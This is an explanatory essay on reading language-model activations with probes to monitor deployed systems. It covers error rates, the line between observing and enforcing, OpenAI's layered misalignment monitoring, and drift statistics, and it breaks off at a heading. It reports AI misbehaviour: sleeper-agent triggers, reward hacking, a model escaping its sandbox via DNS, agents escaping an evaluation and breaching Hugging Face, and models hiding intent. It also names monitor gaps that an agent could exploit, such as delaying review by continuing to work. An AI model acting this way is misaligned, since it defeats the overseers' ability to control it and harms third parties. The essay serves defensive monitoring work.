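# Monitoring the internal activations of deployed language models: observing and enforcing

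## Activations, probes and error rates

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which whoever runs the model can read while it answers users. Monitoring activations means running a small extra program on these numbers to detect some property of the exchange, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack. The company that runs the model can record the program's results for study, or use them to decide when to block an answer, halt a task or call in a reviewer.

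### What an activation is

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the step for layer ℓ like this, leaving out some rescaling:

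h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h′_ℓ is the vector after attention has added its part. An activation is the vector h_ℓ for one token at one layer. A 200-token message in an 80-layer model therefore has 16,000 activations, and the builder of a monitor has to choose which to use. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, read only layer 31 of the 80 in the open model Llama-3.3-70B, after testing which layer worked best. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, joined the activations of all layers into one long vector and found that reading fewer layers let more attacks through.

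### From activation to score

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a chosen property. The simplest is the linear probe:

s(x) = w·h(x) + b

The probe's score for a text x is w · h(x) + b, where h(x) is the text's activation, w is a list of weights as long as the activation, and b is a constant. A higher score means a more suspicious text. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, with three numbers in place of thousands, if h(x) = (0.8, 0, 0.4), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 1.6 + 0 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.8. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

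To find w and b, researchers collect texts labelled by people or another model, run the monitored model on them, and save the activations. They then adjust w and b until the scores predict the labels as accurately as possible, without changing the monitored model. Many probes then convert the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This number is often inaccurate as a probability, and McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated. The conversion doesn't change how messages rank against each other.

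A message has many tokens and a monitor usually wants one score for it. Pooling is the step that gets from many to one. Suppose a message has five tokens with scores −1, −1, 4, −1 and −1:

- Mean pooling averages them and gives 0.
- Maximum pooling takes the highest, 4.
- Last-token pooling keeps only the final one, −1.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations themselves. If the third token gets a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, the result is 2.

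An attention probe has two trained vectors, q and v. Token j gets the weight α_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k), and the message gets the score Σ_j α_j (v·h_j), plus a constant.

The best pooling method depends on the texts. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Attention and mean pooling were among the best methods for this task, and last-token pooling did consistently badly, probably because the stakes are clear only from the conversation as a whole. Averaging can fail when a harmful request is buried in a huge prompt. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for cyberattack requests on very long prompts padded with computer code. An attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the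 long harmless prompts, because its weighted average diluted one harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. When the researchers replaced the average with a maximum at inference time and reset the threshold, the probe missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, since a high score on any single token could now trigger a false alarm. They got a better compromise by averaging scores within short windows and taking the highest average.

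### Why reading activations is cheap

The model must compute its activations to produce an answer, in a process called the forward pass. A probe reuses these activations and adds only roughly one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the total for a probe on all layers of an open model, which they describe as having 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. The probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

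Somebody also has to produce labelled examples to train a probe, and Kramár and colleagues found that training directly on very long prompts raised the cost of training 22-fold. Customers who see only a model's text cannot use probes, because they have no access to its activations.

Probes predate their use in monitoring. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces them to 2015 studies that tested whether word vectors carry grammatical information. By 2024, researchers were comparing activation monitors with classifiers that read only text. *Activation Monitoring* reports that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and that the two made uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to run both. In 2026, accounts of production systems came from Kramár and colleagues for Google's Gemini, from Cunningham and colleagues for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from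 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* for GPT-5.6.

Activations can also be read without probes. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a weighted sum of vectors from a dictionary learned in training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that these components are labeled only later, by inspection. Other systems put activations into words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model answers questions about another model's activations. Natural language autoencoders also produce descriptions, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) warns that these include claims about the text the model was reading that can be checked and shown to be false.

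### Counting the errors

A monitor flags an item when the item's score is at or above a threshold that somebody has chosen. This counts as a flag whether or not anything happens as a result. The ten messages below are invented. The monitor is meant to detect requests for help with a cyberattack, and its threshold is 1.0.

| No. | Message | Truth | Score | Flag at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for code to break into a named firm's server | target | 3.1 | yes |
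| 2 | Student asks how a famous breach worked | harmless | 2.4 | yes |
| 3 | Asks how to hide malware from a virus scanner | target | 2.0 | yes |
| 4 | Asks for a fake bank login page to steal passwords | target | 1.2 | yes |
| 5 | Developer wants a security review of her own code | harmless | 1.2 | yes |
| 6 | Asks how to reset a home router | harmless | 0.3 | no |
| 7 | Attack request dressed up as a short story | target | −0.4 | no |
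| 8 | Asks for a function that sorts a list | harmless | −0.9 | no |
| 9 | Asks for a soup recipe | harmless | −1.5 | no |
| 10 | Wants a birthday card translated | harmless | −2.2 | no |

The true-positive rate is the share of target messages that the monitor flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 2 of 6, or 33%. People often divide by the total number of flags instead, which gives the share of flags that are mistaken (2 of 5, or 40%).

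The two rates together are the monitor's operating point, which changes with the threshold. At a threshold of 2.0, the monitor flags only messages 1, 2 and 3, so the true-positive rate drops to 2/4 and the false-positive rate to 1/6, about 17%. Message 3 scores exactly 2.0. Kramár and colleagues flag only scores strictly above their threshold, and under that convention the monitor would miss message 3 and the true-positive rate would be 1/4. The choice of convention hardly ever matters with continuous scores on large datasets.

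Researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare probes without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random target item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Four targets and six harmless messages make 24 pairs. Among the targets, message 1 outscores all six harmless messages, and message 3 outscores five, all but message 2. Message 4 outscores four and ties with message 5, which makes 4.5, and message 7 outscores three. The total is 18.5, so the AUROC is 18.5/24, or about 0.77. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that scores at random gets 0.5 on average.

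A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold chosen for deployment, because AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that are unusable in practice. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%. They conclude that neither could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user.

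The base rate is the share of traffic that has the target property. In the table it is 4 in 10, which no real service would see for cyberattacks. Suppose instead that it is 1 in 1,000 and that the monitor keeps the error rates it had at threshold 1.0. Among 100,000 messages, the monitor flags 75 of the 100 attacks and 33,300 of the 99,900 harmless messages. Only about one flag in 445 is correct, compared with three in five in the table, even though the error rates are the same. Researchers often balance their test sets, which hides this effect. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, made theirs half high-stakes and half low-stakes.

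The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs it is measured on. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary harmless prompts, but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A single overall rate doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged most often.

### Decodable and used

If a probe separates attacks from harmless requests on fresh data, the property is decodable, meaning that the activations carry enough information for a simple classifier to recover it. This does not show that the model uses the information to work out its answer. Belinkov attributes this gap to the procedure, in which researchers train the probe separately from the model and calculate its accuracy from activations and labels, without measuring what the model goes on to do with the activations.

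*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows by example that a model can be wrong on half of all trials even when a probe can read the correct answer perfectly from its final activation. In the example, the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final activation equals Z. The model gives answer 0 the value 0 and answer 1 the value Z − 2, then outputs the answer with the higher value. Since Z − 2 is always negative, the model always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever Z is 1.

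In a real model, too, the result of an early computation can stay in the vector without any later layer using it, because layers add to the vector. Belinkov also describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where some property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

There are ways to test for use. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, researchers delete the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction and let the model carry on from what is left:

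h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model's behaviour gets substantially worse, that is evidence that the deleted information mattered. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive, because the model may store the same information elsewhere.

A probe may detect a property other than the one its builders intended. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical categories that may be recognising individual words instead. McKenzie and colleagues had this problem with their training data. The first high-stakes examples they generated with a language model relied too heavily on particular words, so they had to rework the procedure and filter out examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify too easily. A cruder failure is for the probe to memorise its training examples. One check is to give those examples random labels, retrain the probe, and subtract its accuracy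 on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the original accuracy is weak evidence about the activations.

Claims about a model's intentions need the most care. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from pairs of prompts that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, one answered yes and the other no. The probe's direction was the average "yes" activation minus the average "no" activation. Its AUROC was above 0.99, though the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that activations with and without the trigger lie so far apart that many directions would separate them, so the result may not show that the probe had found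 an intention to misbehave.

The detector works under either explanation. Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection and triage, but consider it improper to judge a model's alignment or safety from probe results. An operator can infer from a flag that a message's activations resemble those of the labelled positive examples, but can't infer what the model will do next. For example, a probe for cyberattack requests may well score highest on a message that the model is about to refuse.

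## The difference between observing and enforcing

A monitor is used to observe if a different score would not have changed the exchange, the user's access or the model's training. It is used to enforce if a flag automatically causes a consequence, such as a blocked answer or a suspended account. Escalation is an intermediate case, in which a flag leads to a consequence only if a further reviewer, human or automated, decides on one.

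The test concerns the effects of the score, not the effects of having a monitor. A probe might delay every answer by a millisecond, or users might write more cautiously because they know the company is monitoring them. These effects would be the same at any score, so the use can still be observational. A system called a "logging" tool is enforcing if a script reads its scores every night and suspends the accounts with the highest ones.

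### From a count to a closed account

A company can stop at any of several steps between counting flags and closing accounts. The table below follows one message from the invented set in the previous section, in which a developer asks for a security review of her own code. The message is harmless, but it scored 1.2 against a threshold of 1.0, so the monitor flagged it.

| Step | What the operator does | What happens to the developer |
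|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Adds one to the day's count of flags and discards the score | Nothing |
| Per-item logging | Stores the score alongside her message or an identifier | Nothing |
| Offline review | Has an analyst read the message later, to learn what the probe reacts to | Nothing, unless the analyst can act on her account |
| Escalation | Sends the message to a stronger monitor | Perhaps a delay, and a block if the stronger monitor agrees with the flag |
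| Human alert | Notifies a member of staff, who looks at the case | Whatever that person decides |
| Halting or rewriting output | Lets software cut off or replace the answer | She loses the answer |
| Account restriction | Limits or closes her account | She also loses answers to requests that no monitor would flag |

Companies can skip some of these steps. A service can block answers without alerting anyone, and an offline review can end in a closed account. Nothing happens to the developer under either aggregate statistics or per-item logging, but the move from one to the other matters more than it seems. Nobody can trace a daily count back to her, while a stored score with an identifier lets the company act against her at any later date.

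Changing the activations themselves, known as steering, is a separate kind of intervention. Every step in the table leaves the model's computation alone and acts on the text or the user. In steering, the operator adds a vector to an activation while the model is working, so that the model computes something different from there on. For example, the operator might subtract a multiple of the probe's weights:

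h̃ = h − αw

The probe's score then falls by α‖w‖², whatever the text was about. In the three-number example from the previous section, the score was 0.8 and w was (2, −1, 0.5), so ‖w‖² is 5.25. With α = 0.2, the score drops by 1.05 to −0.25. It would drop by that amount even if the model wrote exactly the same answer, so a low score at the steered layer is not evidence that steering worked.

An operator can steer every exchange without a monitor, or steer only when a monitor raises a flag. In the second case, the flag is used for enforcement because it triggers the steering. Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, point out that the direction a linear probe reads in a model's activations could also be used to change them. They built a preliminary prototype and left its quantitative evaluation to future work.

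### Cases near the line

Some probes only decide which items a stronger reviewer reads. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes the published systems of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind as cascades of this kind, in which a probe screens the traffic first and a language model reviews what the probe passes on. If the language model can block an answer, the probe is being used for enforcement. If the developer's message had scored 0.9, the stronger model would not have read it and could not have blocked it.

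A routing probe sends the messages it flags to a stronger reviewer, which can correct the probe when it flags a harmless message. An attack that the probe misses gets no second review unless another safeguard happens to catch it, so the probe's misses are as final as those of an enforcing monitor. This is a good reason to set the probe's threshold low. Whether the whole chain counts as observing or enforcing depends on what the last reviewer can do. If that reviewer only writes labels into a research database, the chain is observational.

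Suppose an analyst reads a log weeks after the exchange and the company bans the user. The result of the test depends on why she opened that record, not on the delay. If she sorted the log by score and started from the top, a lower score would have spared the user, so the company used the probe for escalation. If another customer's complaint led her to the record and she judged the text without regard to the score, the ban would have happened anyway, so the probe's use was observational even though its log contained the record. A company that wants to promise that its scores are for research only therefore has to control who can search the log and for what purpose.

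Filtering training data with a probe is enforcing, even though no user notices it. A company might run a probe over stored conversations and drop every flagged one from its next model's training data. The conversations are already over and nobody loses access, but the scores have changed the model's training. Using scores in the training reward is also enforcing, as in a method from the interpretability startup Goodfire that Booth describes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

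A dashboard is harder to classify as observing or enforcing. Suppose a chart shows that flags for cyberattack requests have doubled in a month, and the company responds by tightening its rules for all users. The chart would have looked the same if any one message had been scored differently, but if all the scores had been lower, the company would have kept its old rules. As a real example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags across the steps of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model receives rewards for doing tasks well. The flags help OpenAI decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run, and pausing a run changes the model's training.

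The test makes most sense when applied to each item and its own score. The dashboard then counts as observational, because people weigh the statistic alongside other evidence and no flag triggers anything by itself. But if a rule stops the run when more than 2% of samples are flagged, the sample that takes the share over 2% does change the training, and the statistic becomes an enforcing monitor whose alarm unit is the run.

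### OpenAI's layered system

A single company can use one system in several of these ways at once. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes monitoring meant to catch models that act against their instructions or without authorisation. Most of the probes in the previous section look for users with bad intentions. Here the suspect is the model, often working as an agent, meaning that it carries out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI numbers the layers from 0 to 3 and puts a human response after them:

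- Layer 0 consists of activation probes.
- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer. It reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent, which can go through the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation for sensitive workloads. It compares the transcript with evidence from outside it, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person.

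The business news outlet NDTV Profit and the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI (2026) both report that OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepted false alarms as a result. Both also report that a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag goes on to layer 1 anyway. According to Diario TI, this is because OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment.

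Reviewers can use such a sample to estimate how many cases the probes miss. Suppose the probes leave a million items unflagged in a week and layer 1 reads about 50,000 of them. If it finds 4 real cases, the best estimate is 4/0.05 = 80 cases among the million. If it finds none, the probes could still have missed several dozen, because the chance that m missed cases all escape the sample is 0.95^m, which stays above 5% until m reaches 59. The sample also can't reveal misbehaviour that the layer 1 reviewer can't recognise when reading it.

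The sample is also a modest safety net. The reviewer has a 1 in 20 chance of reading any one missed item, but if an agent misbehaves in 45 items, each sampled independently, the chance that the reviewer reads at least one of them is 90%.

NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs (those training the most capable models) and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the layer 0 probes and go straight to the layer 1 reviewer. It attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag too much of that traffic to be worth running. Diario TI doesn't mention the exemption, though both outlets report the high sensitivity and the 5% sample.

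Because of the exemption, the probes may have played no part in OpenAI's best-known catch. In September 2026 a model in a training run used DNS queries, the lookups that turn web addresses into machine addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. If the run took the route that NDTV Profit describes, no probe scored it, and later layers of the monitoring system flagged it.

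OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the July incident in which its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The current system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI reports that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay and that OpenAI gives no numerical detection rates. Neither press account attributes the alert to a particular layer, so the result is encouraging for the system as a whole but provides very little evidence about the probes.

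Under the test, layer 0 and the layers above it, up to the human alert, are escalation. Some critical alerts are enforcing, because they automatically pause the affected workload during the investigation. The treatment of training samples is close to observational. When a sample sets off a misalignment monitor during reinforcement learning, OpenAI leaves its reward unchanged and keeps it in the training data. Penalising flagged reasoning can teach models to hide their intent, as OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found. A flagged sample can still contribute to a pause of the whole run.

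According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping alerts to staff active around the clock for every workload. Only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at any hour. Alerts for other traffic go out during working hours, except that OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. An operator may tolerate false alarms at layer 0, where they use some computing time, but not when they wake people up.

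For outside customers, OpenAI's staff don't routinely review flagged cases. Instead, the system can pause a conversation and show the user information about what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Asking the user to judge makes sense for this kind of monitor because a misbehaving agent usually harms the person it works for, but it would be useless against a user who is asking for malware. Diario TI reports that the system covers requests with tools made through OpenAI's Responses API but not through its Chat Completions API.

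Gaps in coverage can matter more than the quality of any classifier. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI safety measures, spent three weeks in July and August looking for ways around an earlier version of the internal system. According to Diario TI's summary of their findings, about 10% of the Codex traffic the system should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the monitor did not check the points at which an agent condenses its earlier work to save space. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay review indefinitely by continuing to work. OpenAI has since added checks at the condensing points and is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for frontier training and internal Codex use. It says it has fixed most of the weaknesses, but METR and Redwood did not assess the later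 changes. By November, OpenAI reported monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

### Probes that stop an answer

Li and Xue built a probe whose score is the final decision. They did so because a separate moderation model usually checks an answer only once it is complete, after a user watching it appear has already seen it. The moderation model they measured also added about 480 milliseconds per answer. Their probe scores each token in under a millisecond as the language model produces it, and can halt or rewrite the answer partway through.

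Li and Xue ran the probe on an open reasoning model with eight billion parameters. They trained it on the verdicts of an existing moderation model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, on prompts and answers from a Chinese dataset covering 49 risk categories. The signal became much easier to read between layers 18 and 21, so they chose layer 21. On 2,444 test examples, a small neural network reading that layer reached an AUROC of 0.942 and an F1 of 0.941, while a linear probe reached an F1 of 0.892. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and the share of flags that are correct, so it is high only when both are high. These figures measure agreement with the moderation model, including where it is wrong. Li and Xue found that the probe was a weaker classifier than the moderation models when tested against human labels. They recommend it because it is faster and uses 100 to 10,000 times less computation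 for moderation.

The designer of a streaming monitor also has to decide how much evidence is enough to interrupt. Take an invented answer whose first seven tokens score −3, −2, 0.4, −1, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1, with a threshold of 0. Li and Xue describe several trigger rules, and three of them work out like this:

- The instant rule fires at the first score that reaches the threshold, which is token 3.
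- The cumulative rule waits for a set number of such scores in total. With the number set at three, it fires at token 6.
- The consecutive rule needs them in a row and fires at token 7.

Waiting prevents one odd token from triggering an interruption, but it also lets through more of a harmful answer. In this example, the slowest rule releases four more tokens than the fastest. Li and Xue also allow a higher threshold at the start of an answer, to suppress false alarms while a reasoning model is still thinking through a request. An observing monitor doesn't need these safeguards, because an analyst can wait for the whole answer and try every rule on the stored scores.

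Goodfire's monitoring service can either observe or enforce, since customers can have it flag an item or block it. The service launched in October 2026 on Baseten, a company that hosts AI models for other businesses. It is meant to detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by cheating, for example by opening a file of answers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), published a month before the launch, describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. A probe can't establish the title's claim, because a signal that accompanies cheating can be decodable without the model using it.

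Press figures for the service include 94% detection with 8.7% false flags and 93% detection with 5.5% false flags. Raising a probe's threshold lowers both rates, so the two pairs could come from the same probe at different thresholds. They could also come from different versions of the probe or different test sets, and we can't tell which from the figures alone.

The meaning of "false flags" matters more to a customer. Suppose it is the share of honest runs that the probe flags, and that 50 of every 1,000 runs involve cheating. The first pair then gives 47 correct flags and about 83 false ones, so 36% of flags are correct. The second gives 46 or 47 correct flags and about 52 false ones, so 47% are correct. If the customer blocked flagged runs, more than half of the blocked runs would be honest under either pair. If "false flags" instead means the share of flags that are mistaken, more than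 90% of the blocked runs would involve cheating. A customer who only wants to read some suspicious runs each week could use the probe under either meaning.

### When acting on a flag is worth it

Observing and enforcing need different evidence because their mistakes do different kinds of damage. Suppose a company learns in March that its monitor's false-positive rate in February was 2%, not the 1% it had assumed. If the company was only observing, an analyst overestimated the number of attacks and can correct the figure from the stored scores. If the monitor was blocking answers, it blocked them for twice as many harmless users as planned, and the company can't undo that. Missing an attack makes the statistics less accurate when the company is observing, but lets the attack through immediately when the company is relying on the monitor to stop it.

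Errors in observation can still be serious. A company might release a model because its probe found no misbehaviour, when the model had misbehaved in a way the probe could not detect. But there is usually time to check the statistic before acting on it, and the check can use better methods than the probe.

An operator who wants to act on a flag needs to know how likely the flag is to be right and what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a flagged item is truly a target, B the cost of blocking a harmless item, and L the loss if a target gets through. If the operator blocks, the expected cost is (1 − p)B, since blocking is a mistake only when the item is harmless. If the operator does nothing, it is pL. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)B < pL, which rearranges to

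p > B / (B + L)

If letting an attack through is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless message, blocking is justified once p, the probability that the message is an attack, exceeds 1%. In the previous section's example, only one flag in 445 was correct, so an operator could justify blocking only if letting an attack through were more than 444 times as bad as blocking a harmless message. Wrongly closing an account does more harm than wrongly blocking a single answer, so it requires a higher p.

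The formula applies when a block prevents the whole loss, but a streaming monitor may act after part of a harmful answer has been sent. If blocking prevents only a share e of the loss, the condition becomes (1 − p)B < peL. If e is one half, the minimum p in the example rises from 1% to about 2%.

Escalation to a reviewer adds a third option. Suppose, in invented units, that a missed attack has a loss of 50, a wrongful block 10 and a review 0.5. Suppose also that the reviewer is always right, but that in 30% of real attacks the harm happens before the reviewer decides. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected loss from a review is then 0.5 + 0.3 × 50p.

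| Probability that the flag is right | Do nothing | Review | Block at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 9.95 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| 60% | 30.00 | 9.50 | 4.00 |

With these costs, the cheapest response is to do nothing below about 1.4%, review from there to 38%, and block above that. All three responses can therefore be justified with the same monitor, depending on the score.

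All of this depends on p. The operator has to estimate p on the traffic the monitor will run on, because neither the probe's output nor a balanced test set gives it. Shadow deployment is one way to do this before the monitor blocks any answers. The harm from errors is even harder to estimate, because wrongful blocks affect users, missed attacks often affect third parties, and the company choosing the threshold may not bear the full consequences of either.

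Observation has looser requirements than enforcement because the analyst doesn't need to know whether any particular flag is right. To learn whether attack requests are becoming more common, for example, she can use a probe whose flags are mostly wrong, as long as its error rates stay roughly constant.

If a company only observes until its evidence is very good, it can let through real harm that it can see. In the table, doing nothing about a flag that is 60% likely to be right leads to a loss of 30 units, more than seven times the loss from blocking. If a company spends three months only logging such flags out of caution, that loss recurs with every flag, and the victims of the attacks bear it. The company will also find its inaction harder to defend than if it had never looked.

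I think this objection is right about strong flags and wrong about weak ones, and an operator can treat the two differently by setting two thresholds. In the table of ten messages, the operator could log every message that scores 1.0 or higher but block only those that score 3.0 or higher. This would block the request for code to break into a named firm's server, but not the developer's message.

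Observation also lets a company learn how its models act without blocking safeguards, a benefit that the cost table leaves out. OpenAI notes that such safeguards limit what it can learn about this behavior.

The risk of observing without enforcing also depends on what other safeguards are in place. OpenAI relies more heavily on sandboxing, which restricts what a model can reach, and on monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment. While the sandbox holds, L is small, so the risk is low. The Hugging Face incident showed how quickly that can change. It began in evaluations where, according to Diario TI, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running.

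Staffing also affects when to block. If a flag arrives at night and nobody will review it until the harm is done, the choice is between blocking and doing nothing. Using the figures above, blocking then becomes the better choice at a 10/60, or about 17%, probability of harm, instead of 38%. A pause that staff can lift in the morning is milder than a block. If a wrongful pause does 2 units of harm instead of 10, pausing is better than doing nothing from about 4%. OpenAI is working on a similar safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

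## What live activation statistics can diagnose

Even a company that only observes can run a probe on live traffic and log every score. An analyst can then use the scores to see when the traffic or the model has changed, and sometimes to estimate how much misuse there is. Finding out why something changed usually takes more than the statistics.

### Statistics that need no intervention

| Statistic | Question it helps to answer | A harmless reason it might change |
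|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores, especially the upper tail | Has a small group of unusual messages appeared? | One customer starts sending long automated prompts |
| Flag rate over time | Is the target property becoming more common? | More people ask harmless questions on a nearby topic |
| Firing rates of named features | Which topics or behaviours are becoming more common? | The feature's label is wrong |
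| Means and variances by product or language | Where did the change happen? | One product gets a new system prompt |
| Disagreement between a probe and a text classifier | Which messages does at least one of them get wrong? | Their builders used different definitions |

The upper tail matters because most things a monitor is meant to detect are rare. Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attacks have the same spread around a mean of 4. If attacks go from zero to 1 message in 1,000, the overall mean rises by 0.004, which is too little to notice, but the share of messages scoring above 3 rises from 0.135% to 0.219%, an increase of more than 60%.

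Flag rates also go up and down by chance, so the analyst needs a rule for when a rise deserves attention. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, where the aim is to notice a real change quickly without raising too many false alarms. A classic rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is day t's flag rate, measured in standard deviations above its normal level, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With k = 0.5 and a flag rate that stays one standard deviation above normal, S grows by 0.5 a day and reaches 4 on the eighth day. An alarm that requires z to reach 3 on a single day would never fire.

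*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a research system that applies CUSUM to a language model choosing between options. The system also measures how far each input's average final-layer activation lies from its nearest neighbours in a pool of familiar inputs. This distance can reveal unfamiliar traffic even without a probe trained to detect it. Simulations set the alarm thresholds so that at most 5% of streams without a shift trigger an alarm.

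With a sparse autoencoder, the analyst can find which of thousands of features fire more often this month, without deciding in advance what to look for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares feature frequencies in this way between groups of stored text. But if the analyst compares 10,000 features between two weeks and accepts any difference with less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, about 100 features will pass even if nothing has changed. She can remove most of these false positives by repeating the comparison on a third week.

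Splitting the data by product or language helps locate a change. If one product's mean score rises but its variance stays the same, all of its traffic has probably shifted together, as it might after a new system prompt. If the variance also rises, a change in only part of the traffic is more likely.

### Estimating how common a problem is

The flag rate is not the base rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed targets. Let π be the base rate, t the true-positive rate, a the false-positive rate and f the flag rate. Flags come from targets that the monitor catches and from harmless messages that it flags by mistake:

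f = πt + (1 − π)a

Subtracting a from both sides gives f − a = π(t − a), so

π = (f − a) / (t − a)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction works only if the monitor flags a larger share of target messages than of harmless ones.

Suppose a monitor flags 0.6% of messages, with a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a true-positive rate of 70%. The estimated share of targets, the messages it is meant to catch, is (0.6 − 0.5)/(70 − 0.5), or about 0.14%. Out of a million messages, about 1,440 are targets. The monitor flags 6,000 messages, of which about 1,007 are targets and about 4,993 are harmless.

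If the true false-positive rate is 0.6%, the numerator is zero, so the estimate falls from 1,440 attacks to zero and all 6,000 flags are false alarms. If the rate is 0.4%, the estimate doubles to 0.29%. An error in the true-positive rate matters much less here. If that rate is 50% instead of 70%, the estimate rises only to 0.20%.

An observing monitor therefore needs calibration too, and on a lot of data. If the company measured its 0.5% false-positive rate on 10,000 harmless messages, sampling error alone leaves a 95% interval of roughly 0.36% to 0.64%. The estimated base rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.34%. With a million harmless messages, the estimate would be 0.14%, give or take about 0.03 percentage points, if those messages resemble live traffic.

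Estimating the base rate takes less work if people can read some of the flagged messages. Suppose reviewers read 300 flags, chosen at random, and judge 50 of them correct. Then a sixth of the flags are correct, and the base rate is the flag rate times that share, divided by the true-positive rate: 0.6% × (1/6) / 0.7, or 0.14% again. The 95% interval is now about 0.11% to 0.18%. This method doesn't require a false-positive rate measured in advance, but the reviewers must be right and the true-positive rate must come from another source.

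Trends are easier to estimate than levels. If the flag rate rises from 0.6% to 0.7% from one month to the next and the error rates stay the same, the base rate has risen by 0.1/69.5, or 0.14 points. A mistake of 0.1 points in the false-positive rate hardly changes this result, because it affects both months equally.

But error rates can change when the mix of topics changes. The probe from Kramár and colleagues has false-positive rates of 0.7% on ordinary prompts and 6.7% on cybersecurity questions. If the share of cybersecurity questions in harmless traffic rose from 2% to 4%, perhaps because a university course had started, the overall false-positive rate would rise from 0.82% to 0.94%. An analyst who assumed constant error rates and a true-positive rate of 70% would report that attacks had risen by 0.17 percentage points of traffic when they hadn't risen at all. The company can avoid this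 mistake by estimating the base rate separately for each topic, if it knows the error rates for each one.

### From an anomaly to an explanation

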